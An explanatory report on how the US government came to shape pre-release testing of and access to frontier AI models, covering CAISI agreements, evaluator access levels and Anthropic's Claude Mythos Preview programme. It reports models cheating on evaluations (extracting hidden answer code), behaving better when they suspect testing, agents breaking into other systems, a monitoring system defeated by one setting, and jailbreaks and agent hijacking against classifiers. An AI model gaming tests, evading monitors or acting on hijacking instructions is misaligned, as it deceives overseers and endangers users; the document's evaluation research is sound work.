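# Government control over who may test and use unreleased frontier AI models

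## How outsiders test a model before release, and how governments enter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases such a model to the public, it often gives a few outsiders access. Some test the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Others use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers can get access to the model. American developers have mostly granted this early access voluntarily, and until 2026 they mostly chose who received it. In 2026 the US government began to influence that choice through testing agreements, an export-control order, requests to companies and an unpublished list of approved organisations.

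Pre-release access happens between a model's main training run and its release. The main run, on a very large body of text and other data, gives the model broad abilities but does little to refine its behavior. Further training then shapes it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international team of researchers, attributes a growing share of recent progress to this later stage. The system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's public account of the model's abilities and risks, describes two typical steps. One is reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. The other is adding classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful content.

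The developer then tests the nearly finished model, and the results can change what it releases. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The same international report warns that reliable testing has become harder, partly because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

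### Why outsiders test

Developers run most of these tests themselves, and they know their own models best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for bringing in outsiders as well, starting from the weaknesses of self-assessment. Colleagues share assumptions and talk each other out of doubts, and a company racing to release has a motive to narrow the tests or sign off early. Outside testers at the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre (CAISI) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed.

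Outside tests also matter to those who cannot check a system card themselves, such as hospitals, insurers and regulators. They have little reason to accept a company's verdict on its own product, and much of the evidence behind it is confidential.

One outside tester may not be enough. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, before its release in June 2026. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misconduct. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, also had early access. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor did. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so. If it did the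 latter, METR has less reason to be reassured.

### Levels of access

The access a developer gives limits what a tester can find. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, usually through an API that connects to the model on the developer's servers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or a limited ability to retrain the model. White-box access gives the tester the model's full internals, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and activations (the values that pass through the network as it works). Developers can also give testers access to their documents, staff and live systems.

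Researchers define black-box and grey-box access slightly differently. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a kind of scratchpad, before its answer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count reading the chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. A tester described as having "only black-box access" may or may not, therefore, have been able to read it.

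Without seeing inside the network, METR (2026) learned something important about GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct but could not determine how capable the model was. Through an API, METR had access to the final model, a version without the usual safety restrictions, and the raw chain of thought. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust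 measurement.

Deeper access lets a tester change a model's reasoning and measure the effect on its behavior. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of an older model, o3, while it worked. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that this experiment is not possible with ordinary black-box access. The result matters for every other test because it suggests that a model can behave better when it believes it is being tested.

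In January 2026 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The best example comes from Anthropic's own researchers, who read the activations of Claude Mythos Preview. They found signs that it recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which it said so openly. A tester who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

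An outsider with access to a developer's documents can check the developer's arguments as well as its models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low". METR read the report alongside unpublished material from Anthropic, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR later issued an updated review, anticipating changes to the report.

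Testers with access to a developer's staff and live systems can find faults that lie outside the model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so much of it would probably have escaped monitoring. Querying the model through an API would not have exposed this fault.

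### Missed dangers against leaks

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues separate access into three parts that a developer can vary: access to the model, information about it, and time. More of each reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that the test fails to detect. For example, if a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who samples 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times in ten. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer without having to sample it. Retraining the model on chosen examples can also bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed.

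Short testing periods also limit what testers can find. With a week or two, testers mostly run the tests they already have and find the obvious problems. They cannot build new tests or repeat those that broke. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But during a longer testing period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

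Deeper access raises the risk of leaks. The probabilities that improve a test can also reveal a model's size and design, and a tester who learns how to defeat a safeguard knows something an attacker would want to know. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting accounts and bringing testers on site. They propose three access levels and think frontier companies could already offer the middle one (grey-box access with substantial information). They regard white-box access as more experimental.

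Attackers do target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The incident is a reason to improve evaluators' security, but hardly a reason to exclude them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a settled academic view that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities can provide such access. It also notes that companies have not adopted all the secure arrangements already possible.

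### The developer's discretion

At the start of 2026, developers decided nearly everything about how outsiders tested their models before release. Brundage and colleagues found that access depended on "developer discretion" and that most evaluators had only a black-box API, if they had early access at all. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. Confidential contracts, negotiated one at a time, set the scope of each test and what the tester could publish. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks before release and none had more than API access, although some of the versions they tested had no safety filters.

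An evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, which seems right.

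Practice has since changed somewhat. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that by September 2026 most outside tests still ran through an API, but that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days inside OpenAI investigating an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then publicly promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, though the companies still set the terms.

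### Four ways for a government to intervene

A government can intervene between a developer and third parties (anyone else who wants access, from evaluators and universities to companies and foreign states) in at least four ways. The mildest is to become a tester itself, by agreement with the developer, which need not reduce anyone else's access. CAISI and UK AISI both work this way. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in July 2026 that, according to evidence given to Parliament, UK AISI gets early access to the main models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

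Officials can also ask a company to hold a model back or share it only with certain users. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that only users the White House had specifically approved could access it. A company is formally free to refuse a request, but in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubts that a firm already in dispute with Washington has much real freedom to do so. Requests also leave an excluded organisation little to challenge, because there may be no published rule or formal decision.

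Export licence requirements are compulsory, and they can apply inside a company's own laboratory because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even within the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply.

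Finally, a law can compel developers to give access they would rather refuse. The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission's AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. RUSI compares this with the US executive order of June 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to models above a certain capability threshold. The US threshold is classified, while the EU's criteria are public.

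### What to judge them by

Participation alone is a poor measure of how government control affects independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators as independent when they can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat the tests, and can keep going over time. A government could help with all of this by guaranteeing access that a developer cannot withdraw, but it could also become another party whose permission evaluators need.

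University groups study questions that no company or ministry has commissioned, and they seldom have a contract to protect them. They need lasting access to the same version of a model so that other scientists can repeat their work. A rule based on nationality would also seriously disrupt their research, since many groups include foreign students and staff.

International access covers foreign companies and governments as well as foreign scientists. RUSI argues that the June order showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, and expects some countries to respond by building their own models or turning to Chinese ones that anyone can download. Countries that take part in testing may still have little control over it. In 2025, several governments' institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili,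 but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model itself.

The last effect is that oversight becomes concentrated in a few government offices. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and because spreading the work makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Some of them work at METR, Apollo and other organisations that stand to do the auditing, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the worry about political misuse holds regardless. But government testers have sometimes seen more than private ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they had failed. Giving the deepest access to one or two public offices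 may catch more dangers before release, but it may also leave almost nobody able to tell when those offices are wrong.

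## The US testing agreements with AI companies, 2024–2026

CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements that American developers sign voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two, both memoranda of understanding, on 29 August 2024, when the centre was named the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, after a 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart.

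*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could therefore decline to hand over a model, or release one against the testers' advice, without breaking the law. In return for giving access, the companies got expert testing, some of it from government agencies that no private firm can hire.

### The 2025 change of name and mandate

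On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. Testing remained part of the new mandate. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also check foreign AI systems for backdoors, follow the international competition in AI and resist foreign regulation that the US government considered burdensome.

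Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was closer to the truth about the testing itself, since CAISI kept looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. But the mandate's examples of risk omit models' ability to do AI research and development, which the institute had tested in 2024. They also omit deception and cheating, the problems that most concerned METR and Apollo in GPT-5.6. CAISI has published some research on cheating, but its mandate gives it less reason to make such problems a priority.

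According to the Commerce Department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word that of 2025, apart from the new term.

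CAISI's mandate rests on the Commerce Department's decisions, and a later secretary could rewrite it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that no law set out CAISI's responsibilities and that nobody in the government or the companies was legally required to heed its findings. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, while UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before a House committee that summer, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

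### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described them as building on the earlier partnerships, which CAISI and the companies had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy programme. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. CAISI now had agreements with five American developers.

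The announcement came a day after news reports that the White House was considering an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, possibly one requiring the government to clear new models before release. The companies had presumably started negotiating before those reports, but a voluntary agreement is more attractive to a company that expects testing to become compulsory.

Within a week the Commerce Department had taken the announcement off its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported on 11 May that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's site. The department gave no explanation. The text survives in a copy that NIST emailed. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* predicted that both critics and supporters of US policy would take the removal as a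 sign of disagreement inside the government. That may be right, but two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its testing had continued as before.

### What a developer hands over

A developer first gives CAISI access to the model, sometimes more than once. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access at various stages of development and says this access continued after release as the company improved its systems. NIST has not said whether CAISI's testers usually work through the developer's servers or run a copy of the model on government computers.

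Developers also frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. An ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. A model without safeguards answers, so testers can measure the ability directly. Anthropic gave government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They could also compare the attack's results with the unprotected model's answers to judge whether it had really produced harmful content.

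Some tests require confidential documents and data as well. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI details of the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards, the detailed rules on which requests to block, and the scores that its classifiers produced. The scores show testers whether a change brought an attack closer to success. Without them, testers who see only that an attack failed have to guess what to change. This help lets testers find faults sooner, but ordinary attackers do not have it, so a successful government attack does not mean that criminals could easily repeat it.

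Specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which consists of national security experts from across government. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, although CAISI's mandate mentions only unclassified evaluations. Other agencies may lead the classified work, but NIST has not explained how the work is divided. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so testing on them may require placing a copy of the model inside a government facility, which would hand over much more than API access does.

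Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer. In the two tests that the American and British institutes published in 2024, the developers received the findings before releasing the models. Anthropic later kept in daily contact with government testers during critical phases, so that it could change a safeguard and have them attack the new version. NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary. Whether or not the company changes anything, officials learn what the newest models can do and how American and foreign developers compare.

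### What the tests found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total also includes tests done after release, and NIST did not break it down, so it is unclear how many releases CAISI examined in time to change them.

The fullest public evidence comes from the two joint tests of 2024. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October, the two institutes examined biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They asked the model questions, had it work as an agent with software tools, had scientists watch it, and compared its results with those of older models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges in the American test, compared with 35% for the best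 older model, a difference of one challenge. On multiple-choice questions about biology research, the model mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes did better than them when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools.

The safeguards did worse, and the American testers got past them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI got a similar result with public and private jailbreaks. Anthropic knew of these findings before it released the model, but NIST does not mention a fix in its account. The institutes cautioned that jailbreak results alone could not show how risky the model was, since a company can have other protections against misuse.

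OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 45% of the same 40 challenges, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. It solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. The tested version had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults but warned that a better-adapted version might score higher. They called both sets of results preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

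These figures describe models that are long out of date, but the tests are still useful as examples of what the institute once published. Its full report on Claude, US AISI (2024), runs to more than 40 pages and includes success rates by category and the instructions for the automated grader. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also describe their methods and results on o1 in detail. Outside researchers could criticise that work and try to repeat parts of it, at least where the test questions were public.

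By 2025 the clearest accounts of CAISI's findings came from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's examination of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but it attacked the product only after release. It found two security flaws that at first seemed harmless because other protections blocked them. The testers combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions cause an AI agent to act against its user's interests, and succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

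CAISI's testers found a way past several layers of defence in a product already on sale, which is strong evidence of their skill. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because early access helped them prepare but did not stop the flaws from reaching the public.

Anthropic's example does include work before release. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some early classifiers let harmful material through if the text falsely claimed that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed this. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic then redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. But Anthropic credits most findings to "government red-teamers", so readers cannot tell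 which ones were CAISI's.

More recent results come mainly from the British institute. Transformer noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The public record does not show whether CAISI found little or reported findings that the companies chose not to publish or could not publish.

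### What the agreements leave unpublished

The government has announced the agreements but has not published their text. Outsiders therefore do not know how much notice a developer must give, how long CAISI has for a test, whether a company can block publication, or what OpenAI and Anthropic accepted when they renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no findings of its own and referred readers to the two companies' posts. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

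The public terms also do not cover whether the government may keep a model, or the data from testing it, once a test ends. An unreleased model with its safeguards removed would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Next Web reported that several federal officials had publicly questioned early government access because it could attract foreign espionage. Research into better technology might eventually reduce the risk, but it does not settle what happens to models tested today. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets organisations compute together securely, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* presents the project as a way to make evaluations secure.

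It is also unclear who receives the results. The TRAINS Taskforce already involves several agencies. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's headline linked the arrangement to concerns about independence. Developers hand over models partly so that CAISI can help make them safer, but findings passed informally to political officials could also become grounds for restricting a model or favouring a competitor.

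There is no public evidence that this has happened. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls of June 2026, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Suspicion alone could still do harm, because a company that fears how officials will use test results has a reason to share less.

### Whether the agreements displaced other testers

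CAISI seems to have added to the number of outside testers when it arrived in 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that METR and the American and British institutes all assessed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* likewise lists CAISI, UK AISI and METR as outside evaluators. OpenAI seems to have kept using other testers after the renegotiation, since METR and Apollo both had early access to GPT-5.6 once the new terms were in place. If the updated memorandum reserved early tests for the government, OpenAI did not follow that clause.

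That evidence covers who took part more than how much access they had. Anthropic could more easily justify sharing classifier scores and confidential documents with a public body than with a small non-profit. Developers also have a limited number of engineers who can support outside testers in the weeks before a release, so government testing could take up time that other evaluators need, even if nobody excludes them. No published figures show whether this has happened.

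UK AISI's later loss of access does not follow from these agreements, though it looks like displacement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1 at first. CAISI had worked alongside UK AISI for two years before that, and nothing in the published descriptions of CAISI's agreements requires a developer to exclude anyone.

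The companies want CAISI to have a larger role. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no individual US state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI also wants a single national safety regime, which would spare it from following different state laws. A stronger CAISI would not necessarily weaken METR or a university laboratory, but if a law accepted CAISI's test as sufficient, developers would have less reason to let other testers examine their models.

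### The case for classified knowledge

The best reason to have a government tester is that assessing some dangers requires secret information. A tester checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon must be able to recognise a correct answer, and the government classifies much of the knowledge this requires. A private evaluator without clearance can measure how willing the model is to discuss the subject, but cannot reliably tell whether its advice would work. Similar problems arise with unpublished software flaws and with intelligence about particular attackers' aims.

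Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company runs the classifier on real conversations with Claude and that early data suggest it works well. In the o1 test, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with cybersecurity, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

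The published results do not show how much secret knowledge added. The American cyber tests of 2024 used public challenges, and OpenAI attributes the attack on ChatGPT Agent to a combination of cybersecurity and machine-learning skills, which a good private team could also have. If secret knowledge led to other discoveries, those are probably secret too, so the argument is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

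Organisations outside government can do this work even when it is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors for the classified benchmark that the White House ordered in June 2026. These centres have secure facilities, experience with the agencies involved, and no financial dependence on AI developers. But they depend on the government, so they would be better able to catch its technical errors than to resist its political pressure. A second cleared team could still check a classified result without publishing the secret behind it.

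## Claude Mythos Preview: a company's access list meets a White House objection

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public, and chose about 50 organisations that could use it. Three weeks later, the press reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 more. This is the first known case of the US government objecting to a developer's choice of who could use an unreleased model.

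### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its coding ability made it unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of flaws within a few weeks that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete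 control of the machine.

Finding a software flaw helps defenders repair it and attackers exploit it. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start. It also had no safeguards that could reliably block attackers without hindering defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cyber abilities as the main reason for withholding it, and notes in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, did not require this. The restriction was therefore Anthropic's choice, and no published rule determined when it would end.

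Fortune (2026) reported that some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, said people should "take this seriously". The danger was real, and the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux confirmed it by patching the flaws, though scarcity may well have helped Anthropic's publicity. RUSI traces the practice of withholding models to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for disinformation.

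### Who was on the list

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing and named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

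The press identified some of the unnamed members. A source told Reuters that Bank of America had belonged to the programme from the start, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, also used the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that other US agencies were still asking to join in mid-April.

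The blacklist in that headline came from a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

Every partner that Anthropic named was American. OpenAI did not join and announced its own security programme, promising to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* reads the phrase as a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list and proposes giving Glasswing an independent board and its own funding. Anthropic had itself suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

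Anthropic's terms restricted Glasswing partners to cybersecurity work, so they could not use their access to evaluate other aspects of the model, such as whether it deceived its users. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* praises the programme for bringing independent parties into testing before release, but those parties were mostly testing their own software. Anthropic separately arranged for outside groups, including government bodies, to test the model for risks involving cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. The White House's objection therefore concerned who could use the model for defence, and there is no sign that it affected those separate tests.

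At first, confidentiality terms also limited what partners could tell others. Anthropic later let them share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

### The White House objection

By late April Anthropic wanted to expand the programme to about 120 organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the expansion, and an unnamed official confirmed this to Bloomberg that night. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that officials told the company they disagreed with its plan. The officials were concerned about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's work.

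The security concern had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the programme, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model. Each new member of the programme adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse. But the group got in when the access list was at its shortest, so keeping it short was not enough to secure the model.

Keeping organisations out also leaves their software exposed for longer. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A delay of several weeks uses up a noticeable part of that time. But Anthropic also said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. New members might therefore have added to the backlog, although a company that scans its own code can assign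 its own engineers to the repairs.

The concern about computing power is harder to assess. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and would have to wait for more. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied, without giving figures, that "compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing new members with the government.

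Later events make the officials' worry look less pressing. Within five weeks, Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large as the one they had opposed. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agencies' technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model and use it on their networks, a problem that more computing power would not have solved.

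Officials did not publicly cite a legal basis for their objection. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June, but no report suggests that anyone invoked it in April. Anthropic could presumably have added the 70 organisations anyway.

Anthropic had strong reasons not to defy the White House. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court, while the White House was drafting an executive action that would let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's designation, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic could have lost that help. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told Axios that when a government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract gains a huge amount of power. She was talking about the Pentagon dispute, but her point applies even more to an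 objection made in private, since a contract at least leaves a document.

### The expansion of 2 June

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. It said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The objection seems to have delayed the expansion by about five weeks without reducing its size. Neither side has explained what changed. Officials may have obtained stricter security or different members, or they may have dropped the matter.

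The new members included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic also explained its choice more fully than in April, saying it had looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it did not publish the list, so outsiders could not check how it had applied this test.

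In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work instead of waiting for an invitation.

### What foreign governments and institutions got

The United Kingdom had access from the start. In April it was already running its own tests, while most European cyber agencies had little contact with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), University of Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested that one reason was that UK AISI had a proven record as a tester, while the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity".

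The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by mid-May and still had no access. The White House cannot be the only cause, since Anthropic had left European authorities off its list weeks before the objection became public. But American influence grew as the talks went on. In late May, a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that any final decision on EU access would probably need the US government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Europe's finance ministers were demanding access for their banks, and the president of the Eurogroup, which brings together the eurozone's finance ministers, concluded that they had to open channels of communication with Washington.

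Days later Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get it. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, and the US issued its export order on 12 June, before ENISA could use the model. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing a successor, Mythos 5, only in September and did not have the newest version.

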